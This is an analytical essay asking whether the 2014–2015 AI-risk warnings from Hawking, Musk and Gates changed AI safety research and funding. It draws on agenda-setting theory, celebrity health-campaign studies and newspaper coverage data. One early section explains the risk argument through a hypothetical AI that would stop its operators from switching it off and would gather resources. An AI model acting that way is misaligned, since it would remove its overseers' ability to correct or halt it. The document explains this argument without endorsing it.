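# Did the 2014–2015 warnings about AI from Hawking, Musk and Gates change what researchers and funders did?

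## What Hawking, Musk and Gates said, and what it would mean for their words to have had an effect

Between the spring of 2014 and January 2015, physicist Stephen Hawking, Tesla and SpaceX chief Elon Musk, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates each said publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. All three were famous, but none was an AI researcher. Over the next two years, AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems reliable, controllable and in line with human aims, grew from almost nothing into a small field. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) estimates that spending on it rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016.

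The 2014–2015 warnings came before that growth, but this doesn't show that they caused it. The order of events would be the same if the warnings had only drawn press coverage while researchers and funders carried on with existing plans, or if the speakers and researchers had all been reacting to something earlier.

### The statements

The earliest warning was an article that Hawking signed with three other scientists, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. One version ran in the Huffington Post in April 2014. Another appeared in The Independent at the start of May under the title *Stephen Hawking*, and was tied to the science-fiction film *Transcendence*, which was then in cinemas. The four mentioned autonomous weapons and economic upheaval, but their main fear was that machines might repeatedly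 improve their own design until people lost control of them. They wrote that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, and that readers should ask what they could do now. MIT News summarised the Huffington Post version as a call for more funding to study the benefits and risks.

Musk's best-known warnings came that summer and autumn. On 2 or 3 August 2014, depending on the time zone, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, to his Twitter followers and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quotes a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Musk feared that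 a superior intelligence would replace humanity, but he asked only that people be careful with AI.

Musk went further on 24 October, while taking questions at a centenary symposium of MIT's aeronautics department. He said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he added that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. Silicon Republic reported that the exchange came more than an hour into the recording, after an audience member asked for his thoughts on AI. Outside reporters made the remark famous, while MIT's own report of the symposium, MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100*, covers his plans for Mars and for reusable rockets but does not mention AI.

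Hawking spoke again on 2 December 2014, this time alone, in a BBC interview. The Associated Press, in *Hawking* (2014), reported his fear that AI able to surpass humans would redesign itself ever faster, that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete, and that the result "could spell the end of the human race". The report contains no request for action. Hawking was again answering a question about AI. The interviewer, Rory Cellan-Jones, explained in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that he had asked it because engineers at Swiftkey, a machine-learning firm, had helped upgrade the system Hawking used to communicate. The BBC's page for the full interview, *Stephen Hawking*, also lists that system and an adult website as topics.

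On 28 January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. According to Quartz, in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*, he answered that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he said, their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. Gates agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned", but he did not call for any action. When another Reddit user raised the regulation of AI the following year, he replied that he had not seen a concrete proposal, as Hutt (2016) reported in *Bill Gates on Reddit*.

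Only two of the five statements made a definite request. The spring article asked for research, and Musk at MIT leaned towards regulation. It was research that grew over the next two years, which matches the request in the article, the only statement that an AI researcher had helped to write. Musk made the same request in 2015. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* quotes him as wanting "vastly more effort" on AI safety than on advancing AI, but by then he was already paying for such research.

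### The worry itself, and the size of the field

The demons and film robots in the headlines poorly conveyed the argument behind them. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, set it out in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. The danger he described comes from a capable system pursuing a goal its makers specified badly, even if the system never becomes conscious or malicious. Suppose a company tells a system to produce as many paperclips as possible, and the system plans far better than its operators do. It would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, since it could make no paperclips while off, and a reason to acquire all the materials and computing power it could. The harm to people would be a side effect. Muehlhauser took from Russell the premises that human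 values are very hard to write down exactly and that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Musk had given a shorter version in the autumn, quoted in Geier's *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (2014), about a machine that keeps improving itself while its "utility function", the measure by which it ranks outcomes, is detrimental to humanity.

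Although Muehlhauser was an advocate, he cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists in which respondents gave an average probability of 8% to an "existential catastrophe" from human-level AI and 40% to an outcome that was good on balance. He also acknowledged that he and Bostrom expected such AI later than most of those scientists did. They still argued for starting the research early because it might take decades.

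Very few people were doing that research in 2014. Farquhar estimated that almost all of it took place at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford, and that the two together spent the $1.75 million. The US National Science Foundation spent about $195 million in fiscal 2015 on its division for information and intelligent systems, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. Farquhar counted only organisations working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligence. He left out mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software, some of which may have been just as relevant.

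The field was so small that doubling its funding took only a million and a half dollars, so growth rates alone are weak evidence that anything large had happened. But one donor or a handful of new researchers could visibly change a field of that size. The idea that a few famous people made a difference is therefore less far-fetched than it would be in, say, cancer research.

### What "an effect" means here

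Suppose a mayor gives a speech about a dangerous road junction, and a year later the council builds a roundabout there. Whether the speech had an effect depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. The council might have built the roundabout anyway, and just as soon. A fatal crash the month before the speech might have alarmed both the mayor and the councillors. The crash would then be a confounder, something else that changed at about the same time and could explain the result. Or the council's engineers might have already settled on the roundabout and asked the mayor to speak to win over taxpayers, which would be reverse causation because the project led to the speech.

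No one can observe what researchers and funders would have done without the warnings. The closest substitutes are earlier trends, dated documents and comparison cases such as the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning in 2000.

Causation may have run the other way for the first statement. The University of Cambridge (2014) announced the spring article as a call for more research and noted that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The article named four institutes as exceptions to the general neglect, including CSER and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Tegmark was helping to found that year. In *transcendence trailer* (2014), a Swedish blog post, the mathematician Olle Häggström guesses that Tegmark rather than Hawking initiated and drafted the article, because it resembled an earlier text of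 Tegmark's in content and style. The affiliations, however, are a matter of record, and they suggest that people already building the field had enlisted Hawking's name for it.

### Three accounts and what they predict

The warnings may have raised news coverage and public discussion without changing any decisions by researchers or funders (the attention-only account). They may have led some researchers or funders to do things they would otherwise have done later or not at all (the changed-behaviour account). Or the warnings and the new research may both have come from earlier causes, such as progress in AI or the work of a few advocates (the common-cause account). We would expect to see different evidence under each account.

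| Evidence | Attention-only | Changed-behaviour | Common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Jumps after each statement | Jumps after each statement | Was already rising before spring 2014, along with AI results and advocates' publicity |
| Researchers' statements | They answer the warnings in interviews and keep to the same work | Some name the warnings as a reason for starting, signing or speaking up | They name AI progress, a colleague or a book |
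| Publications | Stay on the earlier trend | Rise above the earlier trend after a lag | Start rising before the warnings, or rise in step with AI research as a whole |
| Grants | Funders carry out what they had already planned | Dated papers show decisions that followed a warning and cite it | Papers show funders relying on the same earlier sources as the speakers |

A jump in coverage is the easiest evidence to find, but it cannot show whether the warnings changed behaviour or only drew attention, because a jump is likely in either case. Researchers' reactions in the press are not much better evidence. Ben Medlock, Swiftkey's co-founder, told the BBC that anyone working in AI should welcome Hawking's intervention, and in the same interview advised taking any talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". He said nothing about working differently as a result, and a reply like his shows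 only that a warning reached a researcher.

The accounts are also less exclusive than they look in the table. The attention-only and common-cause accounts could both be right if the warnings raised coverage but changed no decisions, while the research grew from older causes. The changed-behaviour account also has a modest version, in which work that was coming anyway came a year or two earlier because of the warnings. This version is much harder to rule out than the claim that the field would not exist without Hawking and Musk.

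Farquhar assumed that researchers who won FLI grants in 2015 spent none of the money that year and 37% of it in 2016, since grants take months to pass through university offices. Papers would come even later, so a flat publication count in 2015 would be poor evidence that the warnings had no effect.

Bostrom distinguished drawing attention to the problem from doing research on it. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview given after a technical research agenda had begun to take shape, he considered the first achieved and said that the task now was to recruit very good researchers.

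### Speech, signature and money

A famous person can contribute in three ways. They can speak, in a tweet or an interview. They can sign a text that others may have written, such as the spring article or the open letter on AI research that FLI published in January 2015. They can also pay for the work directly.

In these months, Gates spoke publicly, Hawking spoke and gave his signature, and Musk did both and also gave money. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) already mentioned, on the day of Gates's Reddit answer, a $10 million donation from Musk for cautious AI research. That was more than five times what the whole field had spent in 2014.

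If Musk had given the same money without speaking publicly, the researchers would still have received it, so the grants show the effect of his wealth and private opinion. They count as an effect of the *warnings* only if the public statements also contributed, for instance by drawing applicants to the programme, persuading other donors, or making the subject respectable enough for a university department. Donors who are worried about AI also do not always fund safety work. Live Science noted that Musk had joined Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain that could think like a person. He had told CNBC in June 2014 that he wanted to "keep an eye on" the technology.

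Signatures are also hard to interpret. They are public, like speech, but organisers collect them, so a signature can be evidence of how well an advocate organised as much as of what the signatory caused.

### What else happened in the same months

The warnings came during an unusually busy period for AI. Deep learning, which trains large layered neural networks on data, had been producing striking results since 2012, and companies were recruiting people who understood it. AI Impacts estimated that equity deals with AI start-ups were worth about $5 billion in 2016 and growing by around 50% a year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the publication of *Superintelligence*, the founding of FLI, the launch of AI Impacts and the film *Ex Machina* for 2014. For 2015, it lists FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, the open letter and the founding of OpenAI, a laboratory that Musk backed.

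Some of these rival explanations are stronger than others. Slow trends don't explain a sudden change well. The National Science Foundation's spending on intelligent systems rose fairly evenly by about 9% a year over 21 years, which doesn't explain why safety research would double in 2015. Progress in deep learning is a stronger candidate, because it was fast and because the speakers pointed to it. Hawking and his co-signatories opened their case with self-driving cars, Siri and "unprecedented investments" in AI. Some decisions also came too early for the warnings to have caused them. Google bought the British AI firm DeepMind in January 2014, months before Hawking's article, and DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis told the BBC that he had agreed to sell only on condition that nobody would use the technology for military purposes.

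Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the hardest case. Farquhar dated the field's rapid growth from the book's publication and did not mention the warnings, so the book looks like a confounder. But Musk recommended it to his followers about a month before its American release, and Gates later said he would "highly recommend" it. East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) gave the release date as 1 September. If a researcher read the book because of Musk's tweet and then changed fields, the warning worked through the book, but if she would have read it anyway, the tweet made no difference. Sales figures could not show which of these happened.

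The FLI conference raises the same difficulty, because the meeting, the open letter, Musk's donation and Gates's answer all fell in January 2015. By April, Tegmark (2015) had reported in *Gates & Musk discuss AI* that Gates had called FLI's new research programme "absolutely fantastic". That public support came after the research money.

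## What theory and experiments suggest a famous person's warning can do

By 2014 social scientists had spent decades studying how public attention to a problem rises and falls, how governments come to act on it, and how new research fields form. Each of their theories has implications for what a celebrity could achieve by speaking, though none is about celebrities in particular. Medical researchers had also measured what happened after famous people talked publicly about a particular medical test. The theories cover the kinds of outcome that matter here, such as a new policy or a new field, but they rest largely on case studies. The medical studies are much more precise, but having a test is very different from changing one's research topic.

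### Public attention and government action

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared how prominent issues were in the news with how important the public thought they were. They concluded, according to Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory*, that the media influence what people think about more than what they think. If so, a widely reported warning from Hawking might get people thinking about AI without persuading them that he was right.

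They also wouldn't necessarily think about it for long. In his 1972 article "Up and Down with Ecology", the economist Anthony Downs argued that attention to many domestic problems goes through a cycle. At first only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public too, and people become eager to solve the problem quickly. Their interest declines once they realise how much they would have to give up to solve it, and the problem then gets only faint, occasional attention. But Downs added that the organisations and programmes created while enthusiasm is high usually survive, and often continue to have some effect.

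In Downs's scheme, a famous person's warning could be the dramatic event. It couldn't keep the public interested, but that might not matter if someone used the months of enthusiasm to found an institute or open a grant programme. His theory therefore predicts that coverage should fall back after the warnings, and that any lasting effect should come from organisations and programmes that began at the peak of attention or soon after it. FLI would not count, because it already existed when Hawking's spring article named it. Critics have objected that Downs neglected the ways attention can last, so continued high coverage of AI would be a problem for his theory, not evidence that the warnings had worked.

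The political scientist John Kingdon was more doubtful about the media's influence. For his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he interviewed people involved in making US federal policy, and the media came up as important in only 26% of the interviews, according to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary. Walgrave and Van Aelst's 2006 review, *The contingency of the mass media's political agenda setting power*, quotes his conclusion that the media mostly report what is going on in government "rather than having an independent effect on government agendas". The studies it covers have more mixed results, and some find only a modest effect or none.

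Kingdon thought that a government acted only when officials recognised a problem, specialists had a workable proposal and the politics were favourable, all at the same time. These conditions usually develop separately, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls the brief periods when they meet "policy windows". A crisis can open a window, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", who look for chances to get an issue on to the agenda. Kingdon also found that prominent people, such as presidents and members of Congress, affect which problems get attention, while academics and researchers have more influence over which solutions officials consider.

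A celebrity's warning could therefore help with the first step, but little would follow unless somebody had a proposal ready. The 2014–2015 warnings made two definite requests, for research and for regulation. Advocates of research could point to institutes that needed money and, by January 2015, to a list of research priorities, but Gates had still seen no concrete proposal for regulation in 2016. If Kingdon's theory about governments also applies to private funders, the warnings should have been followed by new research money but little new regulation, and the research proposals should predate the decisions to fund them.

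Cairney (2017), a political scientist, argues that the flexibility of Kingdon's concepts explains their popularity but is also a weakness, and that most scholars apply them superficially. With hindsight, almost any decision can look like the result of an open window. The prediction about proposals is easier to test because dated drafts could refute it. Kingdon's account would fit badly if the priorities were written for a donor who had already offered the money.

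### Experts and new research fields

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, opened a collection of studies on why anyone would listen to one group of experts over another, which neither Downs nor Kingdon explains. He defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some area and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problems they study, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. One of his examples is the atmospheric scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer.

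Haas argued that decision makers turn to such experts when they are uncertain, but that they do not always recognise how little they understand. It often takes a crisis or shock to change their habits. The experts can cause the shock themselves when a scientific advance or a report reaches the news. A celebrity's warning could plausibly have a similar effect by making a foundation or a ministry realise that it knew nothing about AI risk and needed advice. The warning would not give the celebrity, even a physicist like Hawking, much say over what happened next, because experts gain access to decision makers through their professional credentials, and people without credentials in the relevant field have less influence.

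Haas's collection drew on two views of what decision makers do after a shock. One is that they defer to whoever can give credible technical advice, and the other is that they defer only to advice that serves goals they already have. A donor like Musk, for example, might have consulted AI researchers with an open mind, or he might have looked for researchers who already agreed with him.

On either view, funders' records should show that they consulted AI researchers after a warning and before deciding on grants. The grants should resemble the researchers' priorities more than the speakers' remarks. If funders had already been consulting the same researchers for years, the warning would look unnecessary.

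The evidence behind this theory is narrow. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most research on it looked only at groups of scientists, often in single cases. It is also doubtful whether AI safety had an epistemic community in 2014. Haas required both shared beliefs about causes and a body of knowledge that the experts agree on. If a group had the shared beliefs but its body of knowledge was disputed, he classed it with interest groups and social movements. MIRI and Bostrom's institute seem to fit that description better, since they agreed with each other about the danger but many leading AI scientists disagreed with them.

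Sociologists have a theory for movements of this kind. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, set out to explain when such movements emerge, gain prestige and become stable institutions. A scientific or intellectual movement, in their sense, is an organised, collective effort to pursue a programme of research that other people in the field find contentious. They offered four propositions, which Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes:

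- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints about the main tendencies of their day.
- It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as funding, jobs and prestige.
- Its chances improve with access to places where members can have sustained contact with potential recruits.
- Its success depends on presenting its ideas in ways that resonate with people already working in the field.

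Russell clearly had high status within AI research, but Musk and Hawking did not. Musk's money counted as a resource under the theory, but a tweet did so only to the extent that it lent the subject prestige. A tweet also doesn't provide sustained contact with recruits, as a conference or laboratory does. As for presentation, "summoning the demon" was unlikely to win over people who build AI systems, and might have put some of them off. So under the theory, a celebrity can help mainly by paying and by lending prestige to insiders who do the organising.

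If this is right, most people who took up AI safety research in 2015 and 2016 should have had a grant, a meeting or a colleague that drew them in. If public warnings were enough by themselves, many newcomers with no earlier contact with the movement should also have begun after hearing Hawking or Musk.

Frickel told Muehlhauser he thought ideas win in science when their champions build networks and alliances to support them, and that it is largely mistaken to believe the best new ideas drive science. MIRI published this interview on 28 July 2014, less than a week before Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence*. So at least one leading advocate was already studying how research movements succeed, which mildly supports the common-cause account. The theory is far from established. Frickel and Gross offered the propositions as a starting point based on selected cases, and Frickel said in the interview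 that the field needed explicitly comparative studies because single cases reveal little about movements in general.

### How to measure the effect of one statement

The usual way to estimate the effect of a public statement is an interrupted time series. Researchers measure something regularly, such as the number of medical tests each month, and fit a trend to the period before the statement. They then extend that trend past the statement and compare it with what actually happened. In its simplest form the model is

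*Y* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dD*(*t* − *T*)

where *Y* is the quantity measured, *t* is time, *T* is the date of the statement, and *D* is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The earlier trend is *a* + *bt*. A sudden jump shows up in *c*, and a lasting change in the rate of growth shows up in *d*.

Suppose researchers published 10, 12 and 14 papers on a subject in three successive years. A straight line through those numbers gives 16 for the fourth year. If a famous person gave a warning at the start of that year and researchers then published 25 papers, the estimated effect of the warning would be 9 papers.

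The estimate is reliable only if the earlier trend would have continued. If the field was already growing by a constant percentage each year, its numbers would eventually rise above any straight-line projection, even without the warning. Confounders would also distort the estimate. A comparison series helps detect them if it would have responded to them but not to the warning.

### Katie Couric's colonoscopy

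In March 2000 Katie Couric, a presenter of NBC's *Today Show*, had a colonoscopy live on air as part of a week-long series on colon cancer, which had killed her husband at 42. In *The impact of a celebrity promotional campaign*, Cram, Fendrick and colleagues (2003) examined records of 95,000 colonoscopies performed by a voluntary group of 400 specialists between July 1998 and December 2000, as well as records for 44,000 adults in a managed-care plan. They used linear regression and change-point analysis, a method for finding when a series shifts.

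The specialists performed an average of 15.0 colonoscopies each per month before the broadcasts and 18.1 after, an increase of about a fifth. Adjusted for the earlier trend, the higher rate lasted nine months. In the managed-care plan, the monthly rate rose from 1.3 to 1.8 per 1,000 members. Women's share of the procedures also rose, from 43.4% to 47.4%, although that change was just short of statistical significance.

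The study is fairly convincing because the increase appeared in two separate groups and other kinds of screening did not rise with it. Members of the plan had no more prostate-cancer tests or mammograms in the following nine months than before, according to *Celebrity spokespersons can have a substantial impact on cancer screening rates*, a summary from AHRQ, the US government's health research agency. A general enthusiasm for screening would probably have raised those as well. Other publicity about colon cancer in the same month could still have contributed to the increase. The data stopped nine months after the broadcast, so nobody knew how long the effect would last, as CBS News noted.

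Couric's example was easier to act on than Hawking's and Musk's warnings. Her viewers could book a colonoscopy, which doctors already recommended every ten years from the age of 50. A computer scientist alarmed by Hawking's BBC interview had no comparable established step to take.

### Angelina Jolie's article

On 14 May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had had both breasts removed as a precaution after learning that she carried a faulty *BRCA1* gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She urged women to consider genetic testing. *Do celebrity endorsements matter* (Desai and Jena, 2016) used the insurance claims of 9.5 million American women aged 18 to 64 to count BRCA tests in the 15 business days before and after the article, and on the same days of 2012 for comparison.

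| Daily BRCA tests per 100,000 women | 15 business days before 14 May | 15 business days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| 2013 | 0.71 | 1.13 | +0.42 |

Subtracting the 2012 change from the 2013 change, a method called difference-in-difference, gives an increase of 0.45 tests a day per 100,000 women, or 64%. Desai and Jena estimated that insured women nationwide had 4,500 extra tests in those 15 days, at a cost of $13.5 million. Testing stayed higher for the rest of 2013.

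*Do celebrity endorsements matter?* reports no change in the overall mastectomy rate in the months after Jolie's article. Among women who had a BRCA test, the share who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10% to 7%. Desai and Jena inferred that the women who sought a test because of Jolie were less likely to carry the mutation than those who had sought tests before. A rough calculation supports them. Operations following a test went from 0.071 a day per 100,000 women (10% of 0.71 tests) to 0.079 (7% of 1.13 tests), so they rose only slightly while tests rose by well over half.

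A test was easy for an insured woman, but an operation was painful and irreversible and made sense only for those at high risk. The comparison suggests that a famous person can sharply increase how many people take an easy step without having much effect on how many take a difficult one.

Later work complicates that result. The claims Desai and Jena used did not distinguish preventive mastectomies from those that treat cancer, so the total could have hidden an increase in preventive surgery. Liede, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US*, used the same claims database for 1997 to 2016 to look at preventive operations, excluding women once they were diagnosed with breast or ovarian cancer. They found that these operations increased after Jolie's article and that the increase lasted for years. However, the trend did not change among women who had already had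 a BRCA test, and the effect was weaker when the researchers excluded women with in-situ tumours, early growths that have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

*Longer term effects of the Angelina Jolie effect* (Evans, Wisely and colleagues, 2015) reported more preventive mastectomies in the UK among women who carried BRCA mutations or were at high risk for other reasons. So "no change in surgery" is too strong. Surgery seems to have increased mainly among women who already had a reason to consider it, and that increase would be hard to see in a total for the whole population.

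It is also uncertain how much of the longer-lasting increase was due to Jolie. *The Angelina Jolie effect*, a study of British cancer services, describes the unusually long coverage but also notes that new national guidelines on familial breast cancer came out in draft in January 2013 and in final form on 26 June. In the United States, a Supreme Court ruling on the BRCA gene and new official screening advice came out around the same time as Jolie's article. A researcher named Chen, in ecancer's *Researchers pinpoint causes for spike in breast cancer genetic testing*, said the available data could not show which event mattered more. Desai and Jena chose their 15-day window to limit this problem. The court ruled on 13 June, after the window closed, so the 64% estimate is much more reliable than any claim about the following years.

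If AI researchers responded as these patients did, the warnings would have most clearly affected easy actions, such as signing a letter, giving an interview or buying Bostrom's book. Fewer people would have changed their research topic or opened a grant programme, and those who did would have taken longer and mostly been worried already.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

Researchers have also tested warnings about AI directly, in survey experiments. Because they choose who sees which text, they can rule out earlier trends and coincidental events as explanations for the result. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used this method to test whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accounts of existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned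 about current harms. The same review notes that these results do not show how such accounts affect institutions, funding or regulators' attention.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that warnings can change what members of the public say they worry about. It doesn't show whether anyone then acts, and a change in opinion is also consistent with the attention-only account.

Critics of the warnings have made a larger causal claim, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted investment, which then made people more worried. A supporter of the common-cause account would give much the same reply about 2014, with deep learning in place of ChatGPT. Survey experiments that randomise what people read can't settle either dispute, because both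 concern what investors and institutions did.

Experts may also react differently from the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, who read a text on the subject and then described what they found implausible or problematic in it. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one replied that the current approach would not lead to general AI, while another thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out catastrophe as impossible. The published replies are a selection, and the survey did not measure the effect of a warning. But the replies suggest why results from the general public may not apply to experts, who can check a warning against their own understanding of the technology.

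### From millions of patients to a few dozen researchers

The Jolie study could detect its effect only because it included so many women. An increase of 0.45 tests a day per 100,000 women comes to fewer than seven extra tests per 100,000 over 15 business days. An effect of the same size in a profession of 10,000 people would amount to less than one person. No statistical test could distinguish that from the ordinary movement of researchers between topics, though one person could matter a great deal in so small a field.

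A comparison group is also hard to find. Desai and Jena could use women from 2012, before Jolie's article appeared, but almost every AI researcher in 2015 could have heard of Musk's remarks, directly or from colleagues. Researchers in other branches of computer science could serve instead, but deep learning was changing AI much faster than most neighbouring fields.

Researchers' response is also harder to measure because it is slower. A woman can book a test within days, so a three-week window is long enough. Grants and papers take much longer, so measuring researchers' response requires years of data, and over those years the effects of the warnings are hard to separate from those of everything else that was happening in AI. There is also no clear date dividing before from after, because the warnings were spread over about nine months.

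Musk's own donation may have been the most important single response to the warnings, and an average effect across a population has no meaning for one person's decision. Process tracing is suited to particular decisions like his because it tests a causal claim by following dated letters, drafts and grant papers from one decision to the next.

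## What news coverage and opinion polls show

Any effect of the 2014–2015 warnings should be easiest to find in the news, because journalists respond to famous people within hours. Coverage of AI grew enormously in the 2010s, but most researchers have counted it by year, which is too coarse to separate statements made within nine months of each other. Pollsters seem to have begun asking about AI and human survival only after Hawking's warning.

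### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

The longest record comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They collected everything the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million articles, and kept the 8,000-plus paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, they paid three people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether it was really about AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. The raters also ticked any specific hopes or concerns, such as better healthcare or lost jobs. One of the concerns was loss of control, which the study illustrated with Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, and with the film *Ex Machina*.

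The raters agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. For the hopes and concerns, Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three raters must tick a label for it to count. They tested this on one concern, military uses of AI, by reading every paragraph that at least one rater had ticked. If one vote was enough, 81% of the labels were correct. Requiring two votes removed the wrong labels but also 41% of the right ones, and requiring three removed 82% of the right ones. Many concerns came up too rarely to discard that many correct labels, so they accepted one vote.

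Loss of control was mentioned only 231 times in thirty years. If the raters were as accurate about it as about military uses, roughly 44 of those mentions were misclassified. The true number is therefore uncertain, but errors spread evenly over the years would not create a rising trend.

The share of *Times* articles mentioning AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds became more numerous after 2009. Among articles about AI, the share that mentioned loss of control rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Because AI articles also became more common, the number of such articles must have grown faster than their share.

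Some of this coverage clearly came from the warnings. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article about what worried "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking". But they also quote a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. They call the cause of the rise that began that year "unclear", and note that it followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. The rise began more than four years before Hawking's spring article, as the common-cause account predicts.

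The warnings could still have added to the increase, but the study, which covers only one newspaper, cannot show whether they did. Four of the five statements came in 2014, so that year's figure mixes the months before and after them. The data stop in May 2016, which leaves 2015 as the only full year afterwards. The tripling is relative to the 1980s, but a comparison with 2013 would be more useful. Loss of control was mentioned fewer than eight times in an average year, so a handful of reviews of *Ex Machina* could noticeably raise the figure for 2015.

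Fast and Horvitz looked beyond the *Times* for one result. They trained a program on the raters' labels to recognise talk of losing control, then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The trend resembled the one in the newspaper. In a sample of 100 posts, about eight in ten of the program's labels were right. This is useful evidence that the worry was not limited to *Times* journalists, but it is not very independent, because Reddit users spend much of their time discussing news stories.

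Horvitz also took part in the events he was measuring. He had co-chaired the panel that met at Asilomar, and the study took some of its categories from the panel's work. But paid raters did the labelling, and the article counts don't depend on his judgement, so I see little reason to distrust the trends.

 The hint that publicity about Asilomar helped to start the rise deserves more caution.

### Other newspapers, and searches

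Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five US newspapers for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to mid-September 2018. They report 2,485 articles, although their counts for the five newspapers add up to only 2,211. They analysed a sample of 399, drawing more articles from years with more coverage. The number sampled from each year, calculated from the percentages they give, therefore roughly tracks the growth of coverage.

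| Year | Articles in the sample |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 |
| 2010 | 6 |
| 2011 | 6 |
| 2012 | 9 |
| 2013 | 8 |
| 2014 | 10 |
| 2015 | 24 |
| 2016 | 67 |
| 2017 | 123 |
| 2018 (to 16 September) | 142 |

The number of articles grew by about a fifth a year from 2009 to 2014. At that pace there would have been about 12 in 2015, but there were 24. Someone arguing that the warnings had influence could fairly point out that this was twice the projected number, and could add that Musk's MIT remarks and Hawking's BBC interview came too late in 2014 to affect that year's total much.

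The case is still weak because there are so few articles and coverage grew even faster in 2016, the year DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Whatever drove coverage in 2016 may already have been driving it in 2015. At least half of the increase in 2015 also came from articles mainly about science and technology, which rose from at most four in 2014 to 11 of the 24 articles in 2015.

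Danger was a minor theme throughout. Chuan and colleagues classed 34 of the 399 articles as mainly about threats and 143 as mainly about business and the economy. The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and privacy. Articles that raised a threat to human existence tended to be vague about it. The share of articles that mentioned threats was highest in 2018, more than three years after Gates's answer on Reddit.

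In *Robots vs algorithmes*, Crépel and Cardon (2022) gathered 29,342 articles on AI and algorithms from 47 national news sources in Britain and the United States. The yearly number rose by 163% between 2015 and 2019. The numbers of articles on art, culture, the economy and technology in the same sources were fairly stable, so the growth was specific to AI rather than the result of newspapers publishing more overall. But the collection starts on 1 January 2015, after Hawking and Musk had spoken, so it contains no earlier coverage for comparison.

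News coverage offers some evidence on whether alarm faded. Crépel and Cardon used a machine-learning model to pick out 2,091 articles with critical headlines. About 18% were about future machines that might surpass people or wipe them out, and these appeared fairly steadily over the five years. Articles about killer robots and self-driving cars were concentrated in 2017 and 2018 and then declined. If the warnings had set off the short burst of alarm that Downs's attention cycle predicts, articles about the end of humanity should have been most common in 2015. Crépel and Cardon found no such peak, though they caution that their collection is not representative.

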